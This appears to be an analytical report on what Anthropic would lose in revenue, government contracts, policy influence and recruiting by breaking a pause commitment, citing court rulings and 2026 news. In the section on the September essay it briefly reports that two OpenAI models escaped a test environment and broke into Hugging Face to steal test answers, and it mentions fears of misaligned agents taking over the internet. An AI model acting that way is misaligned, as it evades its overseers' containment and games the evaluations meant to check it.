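About 24.5% of the loss was the market correcting a price that the false accounts had inflated. Another 8.8% reflected expected fines and settlements. The remaining two-thirds was lost reputation, which came to more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and a further $3.08, of which $2.71 was due to lost reputation.

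The exact figures are uncertain. The reputational loss is what remains after the subtraction, so it includes the effect of anything else that frightened investors at the time, such as a greater chance of bankruptcy. The sample also contains only companies that the authorities caught and pursued. But the reputational loss is so much larger than the legal one that moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

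*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws also lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties cost them. Larger penalties went with larger losses. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. It measured share prices over the two days around the first press report and compared the losses with the fines, which the researchers could document in 148 cases.

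Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original data and got the same result. When they applied it to more recent violations, share prices fell by less, and the average reputational penalty was again too small to distinguish from zero.

The usual explanation is self-interest. Investors who have been given false accounts expect more of them, and customers who have been cheated expect to be cheated again. A factory that poisons a river harms people downstream, most of whom buy nothing from it. Its customers may disapprove, but they still get the same goods at the same price and have little reason to expect worse treatment themselves.

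### Which case a broken pause resembles

A pause commitment protects the public from a catastrophe, so breaking one seems much closer to polluting a river than to falsifying accounts. That comparison may overstate Anthropic's losses, because polluters pay fines, and their market losses roughly match those fines. Anthropic would usually owe nothing for breaking a voluntary promise, unless it also made the kind of false statement that California law forbids.

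One reason to expect a larger loss than a polluter's is dishonesty. Most polluters have not made the public a specific, dated promise and then secretly broken it. A customer might infer that managers who lied about the pause would lie about other things, and some of Anthropic's assurances to customers are hard to check. For instance, Anthropic says it has never trained its models on business customers' data without permission and never will. A bank cannot inspect every training run, so it relies partly on Anthropic's word.

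Karpoff and colleagues found something similar among companies that had falsified their accounts. Reputational losses were larger for companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are commitments that others expect a company to keep but no court would enforce. Anthropic probably relies on them heavily. This is the strongest reason to think that Anthropic could lose business customers through a quiet breach. It applies much less to an open revision, which involves no lie.

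Anthropic also has public shareholders now, and it would be deceiving them if it said it was observing the waiting period when it was not. The research on false accounts may not apply to this deception, because false accounts make a company look more profitable than it is. Shareholders who learned that Anthropic had secretly started its research four days early would have been misled about its honesty and perhaps its legal risk, but not about its earnings, and some might be pleased with the head start.

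Breaking the promise to pause could also lead to an accident. For example, a model that Anthropic should have held back could break into a customer's systems. Customers would then have an excellent reason to leave, but they would have the same reason if Anthropic had never promised to pause. The loss would therefore be due more to the accident than to the broken promise.

### Sales after February 2026

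Anthropic withdrew its broadest pause commitment on 24 February 2026, about two-thirds of the way through the first quarter. If many businesses had been buying Claude because of that commitment, sales should have been weaker in the spring. The table gives revenue by quarter. The figure for late 2025 is the annual total minus revenue for the first nine months.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
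|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Sales grew fastest in the first full quarter after the change. Investors did not seem troubled either. Their valuation of Anthropic rose from $380 billion on 12 February to $965 billion on 28 May.

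This rules out a mass departure but not a modest one, because revenue grew so fast that an outsider couldn't have detected a modest loss. Suppose the change cost Anthropic 2% of its second-quarter revenue, or about $240 million. Without that loss, revenue would have grown by 149% instead of 144%.

The Super Bowl campaign, a $30 billion funding round and the public fight with the Pentagon also fell within a few weeks of the February policy change, while new models were bringing in customers. The Pentagon dispute makes the effect on reputation especially hard to judge, because Anthropic was giving up one safety promise while refusing, at some cost, to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A customer who followed the news could have come to trust its word either more or less.

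The larger difficulty is that Anthropic made its February revision openly. Its sales that spring are therefore decent evidence that business customers will tolerate an open revision, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to a lie.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the third-quarter slowdown on a period of weaker models relative to OpenAI's and on the data retention rules for Fable, and mentions a claim that customers use less AI in the summer. He does not mention the February change, although he had been one of its harshest critics. Price cuts and discounts also contributed, taking about $600 million off revenue between the second quarter and the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

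### A rough estimate

Nobody has measured how much of Anthropic's revenue depends on keeping its public promises. The ranges below are judgments, based where possible on what is known about its customers. They assume annual sales of $80 billion and count only business lost because Anthropic broke or altered the promise, not because of any accident that followed.

| What customers learn | Share of yearly revenue lost | Amount | Basis for the range |
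|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has openly weakened a pause commitment | 0 to 1% | Up to $0.8 billion | No visible effect after February 2026 |
| Anthropic secretly broke one, but customers still trust it with their data | 0 to 4%, most likely about 1% | Up to $3.2 billion, most likely about $0.8 billion | The top of the range is one average top-five customer |
| Anthropic secretly broke one and lied about it, and customers now doubt its word on data too | 4 to 21% | $3.2 billion to $16.8 billion | From one to all five of the largest customers |

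The last row is by far the least certain. A loss of that size would require large buyers to treat a lie about research schedules as a warning about their own data, and then decide that a competitor was more honest. Many would probably ask for an audit or stricter contract terms first, as they did over data retention. Some would decide that holding the data and encryption keys themselves was enough protection.

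A loss of 1% would be unpleasant but ordinary for this company. Price cuts reduced its revenue by nearly as much in a single quarter. Fried reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules or terms of service. Strictly enforcing those terms could therefore cost it several times as much as the most likely result of a quiet breach.

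The effect of losing a customer on profit would depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic had to spare. In the third quarter it was so short of capacity that it spent $5 billion on computing under short-term deals, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. While the shortage lasts, a customer's departure frees up machines for other customers or lets Anthropic rent fewer machines at short-term prices. If demand weakened, the same departure would hurt profit far more, because Anthropic has signed multi-year computing contracts that require minimum payments whether or not it uses the machines.

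## Defense and civilian government contracts

Governments buy far less from Anthropic than businesses do, but they have powers that businesses lack. A government can tell all its agencies to drop a supplier on the same day, warn its contractors away from that supplier, and restrict whom the supplier may sell to. The US government did all of this to Anthropic in 2026, though not in response to a broken pause. The worst of it was punishment for refusing to give up two restrictions, so the dispute is hard to use as evidence of how officials would react if Anthropic abandoned a restriction it had placed on itself.

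### How the dispute with the Pentagon unfolded

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, which sells data software to governments. The relationship was good at first, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

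In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered, legally purchased data into a full picture of someone's life.

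On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the supplier's use in government work. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating the company as a danger in one threat and its product as essential in the other.

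Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

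Hegseth based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It has won in one and lost in the other.

Anthropic won in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, given it no chance to respond first, and misapplied a law aimed at saboteurs. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. By August it had backed away from that claim, and its only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that it could not trust the company. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

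Anthropic lost on 25 September, when a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude. This case concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in its own or its contractors' continued use of Claude.

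On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). There was no sign of a decision as of 6 December. The government had also appealed Lin's March order, but a third court put that appeal on hold until the Washington case ends (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

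### The revenue at risk

Before the dispute, Anthropic expected its public-sector business to bring in "several hundred million dollars" a year in 2026. That business had quadrupled between December 2025 and the end of January, and the company expected it to reach billions within five years.

After the February orders, chief financial officer Krishna Rao told the court that Anthropic could lose hundreds of millions to multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The range was wide because nobody knew how customers would interpret Hegseth's announcement. Taken literally, it would have stopped a defense contractor from using Claude even in a customer-service chatbot. Government lawyers conceded in March that this part of the announcement had "absolutely no legal effect at all", which makes losses near the top of the range less likely.

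The table compares these amounts with Anthropic's sales at two dates. At the time of the designation, the company was on track for almost $20 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. By the end of October, that had risen to about $80 billion. Anthropic gave no exact figures for the last two rows, so those amounts are illustrative.

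| Revenue | Amount per year | Share of $20 billion (March) | Share of $80 billion (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement, if fully spent | $100 million | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| All public-sector sales expected in 2026 | Say $500 million | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| A loss of "multiple billions" | Say $3 billion | 15% | 4% |

The October column is based on the assumption that government sales stayed flat while the rest of Anthropic's revenue grew. If they grew as fast as the rest, they would still be about 2.5% of the total. Under either assumption, direct government sales are a small part of Anthropic's revenue.

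Anthropic had a reason to stress its losses in court, because it had to show serious harm to win the injunction. But Semafor reported that in public the company had insisted the designation would have little impact on its business.

Anthropic lost three deals, worth more than $180 million in total, that were about to close. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the government's actions meant for them.

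The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had gone up and that it had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin answered that her own injunction had restored the previous state of affairs. Both points are fair, so nobody has seen what the full set of penalties would have cost Anthropic. Its sales grew rapidly that spring, which hides whatever it did lose.

The prospectus does not establish the amount either. Anthropic warned, without giving a figure, that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the February order and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

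In his February statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had forgone "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is his own, and he gave it while arguing that the company was patriotic. If it is roughly right, Anthropic had already given up about as much for a policy as its whole US public-sector business was expected to earn in a year. It then risked that business too, to keep two restrictions. Losing government customers would hurt, but the company's record suggests that a loss of this size would not by itself decide whether it kept a promise.

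### Defense buyers

The Pentagon was angry that a supplier wanted to limit how the military used a product it already had. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. A pause commitment, by contrast, limits what Anthropic does with its own models. Halting the training of a new Claude would not limit military use of the current one. The district court found it undisputed that a model installed on the Pentagon's systems does not change by itself and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down.

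A pause would, however, make the Pentagon wait for the next model, and if the pause were long, the Pentagon would probably turn to a competitor. The threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that some officials would rather compel delivery than wait. If Anthropic ended a pause early, most defense buyers would probably not care, and some would be glad to have the new model sooner. Hegseth issued a strategy memo in January with a section on responsible AI subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", so he seems unlikely to punish a company for ending a pause early.

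The one partial test so far came on 24 February, when Anthropic withdrew its 2023 pause commitment by publishing version 3.0 of the RSP. Hegseth delivered his ultimatum the same day. A spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the new policy was unrelated to the Pentagon talks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Overhauls Core Tenet of Its Safety Policy*.

The other evidence mostly supports the denial, although the timing looks suspicious. Anthropic's staff were discussing a replacement for the policy in January 2025, months before the Pentagon demanded new terms. The court describes negotiations over restrictions on use, and the Pentagon did not cite any promise about training as a reason for the designation. If Anthropic dropped its promise to please the government, it failed, because the president banned its products three days later.

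Breaking the promise secretly could hurt Anthropic more with defense buyers than revising it openly. The Pentagon's remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version of Claude to suit its own moral views. Lin found no evidence that it would. But suppose Anthropic had told the public that it was observing the 14-day waiting period, and a leaked document showed that it was not. Officials who already disliked the company would then have proof that it had lied about how it develops its models, and they could use this against it even if they didn't care about the waiting period.

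A judge who read the law as Lin did would probably find that starting research four days early falls far short of sabotage. The September ruling may give officials more discretion. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

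Defense contractors would mostly follow the Pentagon. In March, Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the designation because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome were more cautious, suggesting in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor making that assessment has to consider its own eligibility for military work, and Anthropic's record on pausing would hardly affect its decision.

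### Intelligence agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the Pentagon. Yet in April, within weeks of the designation, the NSA was deploying Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model, according to news reports cited by the court. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) mentions a June report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the agency to work on offensive cyber operations. The NSA apparently wanted the model enough to use it despite the Pentagon's view of Anthropic.

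These agencies also have the best reasons to value some kinds of pause. They know how foreign spies steal technology, and a stolen copy of a strong hacking model could be used against the United States. If Anthropic promised to delay a model until its weights were secure, then broke the promise and China stole the weights, intelligence officials would be furious, mostly about the theft. But the broken promise would make it harder for Anthropic to blame bad luck.

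The release of Mythos shows that officials like restraint when the government still gets access. Anthropic withheld the model from general release in April, briefed senior officials at several agencies, and later gave government partners access. By Anthropic's account, it had "productive and constructive" talks with the White House on 17 April about working together. In May, according to a GovCon Wire headline, a Pentagon leader saw "opportunity" in the model, although the department had designated Anthropic a security risk two months earlier.

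So holding back a release probably improved Anthropic's standing with the government. But officials could still use the powerful model, while most of the world could not. A halt in training would deny the next model to officials too, so the government's goodwill in April is weak evidence that they would welcome a halt.

### Civilian agencies

Civilian agencies brought in little money at first. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (General Services Administration, 2025), presumably to win users who would pay more later.

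The purchasing agency removed Claude from its shared AI platform the same day Trump gave his order. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS", meaning on the president's orders. The Treasury, the Department of Energy and others followed within days. Lin's injunction in March covered 17 agencies, including the Pentagon.

There is no sign that any civilian agency had reached this decision on its own. The only earlier complaint the government stressed in court came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Like the business customers who fought the data retention rules, the agency was complaining about a safeguard that interfered with its work.

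By April the direction had changed again. The White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and NASA had begun to deploy it. Civilian agencies therefore behave more like one large customer directed by the White House than like 16 separate customers. Anthropic would probably lose none of this business by breaking a promise to pause unless the president took an interest, in which case it could lose nearly all of it in a week.

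### Governments outside the United States

Very little is known about what other governments pay Anthropic. Crypto News Navigator reports a three-year memorandum of understanding with Rwanda that covers health, education and other public services. Such memorandums are often statements of intent, and the report gives no price.

In principle, foreign governments have more reason than American ones to care whether Anthropic keeps its word. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could reach them too, and they cannot inspect the company or order it to stop. But they have little influence. A government that stopped buying Claude in protest would probably have to buy from an American or Chinese competitor with weaker commitments. Losing access would also be a more immediate worry than Anthropic's promises, because Washington had shown in June that it could cut off foreign users overnight.

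### The June order against two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited national security, but Goldstein writes that it did not define its concerns. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The department later lifted the restrictions and the models came back, but Business Standard reports that Anthropic warns of similar future actions in its prospectus.

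The order came less than four months after Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. One part of the government thought the company was holding back too much, while another thought it was giving too many people access. The government's reaction to a broken pause would therefore depend on which officials handled the matter and what they feared at the time.

The order is good evidence that officials sometimes want a stop, but it only restricted who could use two finished models. It did not require Anthropic to halt training or to stop using the models in its own research, which are the activities that most pause commitments cover. Of Anthropic's promises, the November hold on general releases is closest to the Commerce Department's apparent concern. If the company broke that promise and foreign hackers exploited the new model, the department might well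 step in.

Even then, the promise would matter little. The department acted in June without Anthropic having broken its word, and it could do so again. Officials who badly want a model off the market can order its removal, so they have less reason than the public to rely on the company's reputation or to punish the company for damaging it.

### The likely loss

Anthropic would probably lose no government business by openly revising its promise, since officials showed no interest in the revision it made in February. It would most likely lose none by secretly breaking the promise either, unless an administration already wanted to act against the company and found the deception useful. In that case, Anthropic could lose most of its US public-sector sales, somewhere between 0.5% and 3% of its revenue, along with some business from defense contractors. How likely this is depends much more on who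 is in office, and on Anthropic's relations with them, than on which promise it broke.

A long pause might put government contracts at more risk than breaking the promise would. The government imposed its harshest penalties after Anthropic refused to give the military something it wanted, and a pause that delayed the next model by six months could look like another refusal. Anthropic could reduce this risk by explaining the pause as protection against foreign theft and by keeping current models available to the military. But fear of losing government contracts gives the company little reason to keep a promise to pause, and in some circumstances it would be a reason to break one.

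## Influence on AI policy

Anthropic has spent years trying to shape government rules for AI. A company that wants every developer to accept a restriction usually has to show that it can operate under one itself. If Anthropic promised to pause and then didn't, lawmakers and rivals might stop listening to it. This loss of influence would not appear in its accounts, but it could matter a good deal to leaders who say they founded the company to make the whole industry safer.

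### The race to the top

Anthropic calls its method of influence a "race to the top". The company adopts a safeguard and shows that it is effective and practical. Rivals copy it because they want the same customers and staff, or don't want to look careless. Once several companies follow the practice, legislators can require it of everyone, and companies can hardly object that it is impossible.

Amodei denies that the phrase means building safe AI faster than others can build the unsafe kind. He admits, though, that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds up the field by being ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a bad tradeoff in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because rivals follow Anthropic toward more powerful AI as well as better safeguards, and he considers even Anthropic's safeguards woefully inadequate.

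A pause is harder for rivals to copy than most safeguards. A rival can copy a classifier and keep working, but if Anthropic stops training, its rivals get a chance to overtake it that they would lose by stopping too. A short, fixed wait is easier to copy because it sets a company back less, and a company that has tried one can show that it survived.

### What rivals and legislators copied

When it replaced the RSP in February, Anthropic said the original had led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. It also said the principles behind such policies had helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act. All three require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

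These are Anthropic's own claims, and independent evidence only partly supports them. METR's comparison of companies' safety policies confirms that the policies are similar, even in having conditions for halting development. But METR was itself promoting this kind of policy in 2023, so OpenAI and Google could have taken the idea from METR. They could also have arrived at it under the same public pressure.

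The laws also resemble the RSP, but Amodei writes that Anthropic's support helped pass the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois. Some of the influence that the company credits to its example may therefore come from lobbying, which it could continue after breaking a promise.

Legislators mainly adopted the RSP's idea of disclosure. A law that requires a company to publish a framework leaves the company to decide when, if ever, it would stop training.

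The California, New York and EU rules came before the February reversal, so they cannot show whether it reduced Anthropic's influence. A later breach would not undo these rules, because they bind Anthropic's rivals however Anthropic behaves. It would put at risk only Anthropic's influence over future rules, which the company wants to go much further. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough, and Amodei wants regulation modeled on the agency that oversees aircraft safety.

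### The June proposal

The first real test of Anthropic's influence after February came on 4 June, when the company proposed that the leading developers find a way to slow down or pause together. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* describes its plan to explore the idea with others and help build systems for checking that rivals had stopped. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI.

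Critics quickly brought up Anthropic's record. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company had recently dropped a similar pledge. Outlook Business quotes David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, complaining that Anthropic warned of the end of humanity and then "race[d] ahead anyway". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, thought the company was preparing for its share sale by getting people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take". A commentary carried by Singapore Law Watch called Anthropic "not the most reliable of messengers", citing its work for the National Security Agency and the suspicion that its warning was also advertising. From the other side, ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* objected that the company had not asked for a pause at all.

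The February reversal made some of these charges easier to believe, especially Marcus's. But most of them amount to the complaint that Anthropic was building the technology it warned about, which critics could have made while the 2023 promise was still in force. Others judged the proposal on its merits. Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought Anthropic was "absolutely right" to issue the warning but had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, found the idea less far-fetched than it would have seemed shortly before.

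### The September essay

Three months later a similar proposal went down much better. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that safety work could keep up. He was not asking them to halt training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
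2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Leaders of rival AI companies backed Dario Amodei the same day his essay appeared. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay was published. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed by lunchtime. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

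The summer's security incidents explain the difference between June and September much better than the February reversal does, because the reversal came before both. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Fortune (2026) reports that a letter from AI company employees about slowing development followed the break-in. On 4 September, eight days before Amodei's essay, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify.

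Amodei said he changed his mind because of the Hugging Face incident and because AI progress had been much faster since about the summer. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of equally misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

The rivals also had political reasons to agree with him. The midterm elections were less than two months away, data centers were unpopular, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

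Anthropic's credibility could explain a smaller part of the response. In June the company had mostly offered to study the problem, whereas in September it took the first step before asking anyone else to. It may also matter that the rivals endorsed Amodei's text rather than an earlier letter. But agreeing with a competitor on social media commits a company to little, and none of the three endorsements included a specific limit. The reversal clearly did not end Anthropic's ability to set the agenda, though it may have weakened that ability. The incidents were alarming enough that a moderate loss of trust might not have shown in the response.

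### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is a one-page voluntary agreement on safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it, but told reporters it was only "a start".

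Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures, and its terms fit that account. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists protection against AI accessing systems it should not, which had happened over the summer.

Anthropic may have influenced the part of the accord about outside evaluators. Amodei had proposed them 17 days earlier, and he later wrote that the accord had advocated similar steps for the whole industry. But audits are an obvious remedy after a series of accidents, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell whose idea prevailed. Amodei seems to have got nothing on speed, since Basu sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

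The White House is also very unlikely to have acted out of trust in Anthropic. Five days before the signing, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a memo by a political adviser to Trump that was circulating in the White House. The memo tied Amodei to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with charitable resources, and accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline". Amodei says he is not a member.

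### Distrust and political backlash

The clearest case of Anthropic losing trust in Washington came in October, over its candor about safety incidents. Amodei had attended the late-September gathering with Trump without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the next evening. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes one official as saying, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews.

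That same month the company circulated a draft AI safety bill that included federal preemption, under which federal law would override state AI laws. Anthropic had broadly opposed preemption, and says it still does unless the federal rules are rigorous. One of its senior policy officials then walked back parts of the bill. Curi reports that this made Washington trust the company less.

These complaints come partly from unnamed people in an administration that already disliked Anthropic, which makes them somewhat less reliable. But they are better evidence of how officials would react to a quiet breach than anything that followed the February reversal. Officials had shown no interest when Anthropic openly withdrew a promise, but they were angry when they thought it had kept something from them, even though it eventually disclosed the incidents. They would presumably have been angrier if a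 reporter had revealed the incidents instead of the company.

Anthropic also faces the opposite risk of being punished for taking safety seriously. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that its positions on regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic still expects to continue its political advocacy. The warning is less speculative than many in the prospectus, given the Pentagon dispute and the memo. In October, Senator Bernie Moreno also wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary".

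Breaking a promise to pause could strengthen the case of Anthropic's opponents. A few might welcome faster progress, but many already suspect that its safety talk is a pretext for regulatory capture, meaning the use of regulation to hold back competitors. In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know what their proposals were really for. Anthropic did not take up the dare in its prospectus, which Mowshowitz read to mean that the company would bring in evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The 14-day waiting period, announced a month later, goes slightly further and partially answers Sacks. If Anthropic broke it, he could say he had been right.

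### The proposed legal waiting period

The waiting period is also a small trial of a law Amodei wants. His November essay outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the wait of 60 to 90 days), and broader measures to pace frontier AI development. States could mostly go further than the federal law, and companies that complied with it would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

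Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shorter figure. Reuters attributes the gap to pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demand for new models. Amodei answers that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

If a leaked record showed that Anthropic's researchers had started using a new model on day 10, opponents would say that the breach discredited the law's proposer. If Anthropic could not wait 14 days, a length Amodei chose himself, a senator could reasonably ask why anyone should believe that 60 days was practical. This would damage the race to the top at its first step, where the company has to show that the safeguard works.

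Supporters could draw the opposite lesson, that voluntary promises fail under competition and only a law would work. Anthropic made much the same argument when it rewrote the RSP in February. A legal wait would apply to every developer, so none would have to fear that a rival was using the two or three months to get ahead. The breach would also help legislators write a better law, with inspections and penalties they might otherwise have thought unnecessary.

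The supporters would have the better argument, since the need for a rule does not depend on the honesty of whoever suggested it, but they might not win. In June critics used Anthropic's conduct to dismiss its proposal, and by September frightening events had made a similar proposal popular despite that conduct. A breach could therefore defeat the bill if it were discovered in a calm year, but might speed up the bill's passage if it were discovered soon after a serious accident.

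Much would also depend on whether Anthropic broke its promise openly. If it ended the experiment publicly and explained how much ground it had lost to rivals, legislators would learn how far a company falls behind when it waits alone. If it cheated in secret, they might believe that a leading developer had kept to the wait without much trouble, and choose the length of the legal one on that basis. Once the truth came out, opponents of the law could attack both the evidence for it and the company that had supplied that evidence.

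If Anthropic quietly broke its promise, it would therefore probably lose most of its say in how the law was written, even if the law itself survived. That is a real reason to keep the promise for leaders who want such a law as much as Amodei says he does, especially while Congress might still act. If Congress rejected the law for good, Anthropic would have much less influence left to lose by breaking its promise.

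## Recruiting and keeping staff

Anthropic's conduct also helps it hire, according to its chief executive. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because of "some responsible or positive practice X". He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in X after a few candidates do this.

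If so, Anthropic could lose both recruits and influence by breaking its promise. Some candidates would go elsewhere, and rivals would hear less often that responsible conduct attracts staff. A candidate could also use Amodei's method against Anthropic by telling the company that she chose a competitor because of the broken promise.

But Amodei gives no number for "many", and X could be a practice unrelated to pausing. He is also relying on what people told him as their new chief executive, and someone who joined for the shares would probably give the safety research as their reason.

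### Who relied on the promise to pause

Apart from the critics' general claim, there is little direct evidence that job-seekers relied on the 2023 promise. Karnofsky had seen few specific cases and could recall none firsthand. This is only mild evidence against the critics, since people who choose a job partly because of a policy rarely say so, and those who stay away have even less reason to.

Thomas thought recruits had cared more about the earlier impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The critic says the company then released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. The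 critic advises employees and potential recruits to treat Anthropic as a normal frontier lab. Many employees deny that Anthropic ever made such a promise.

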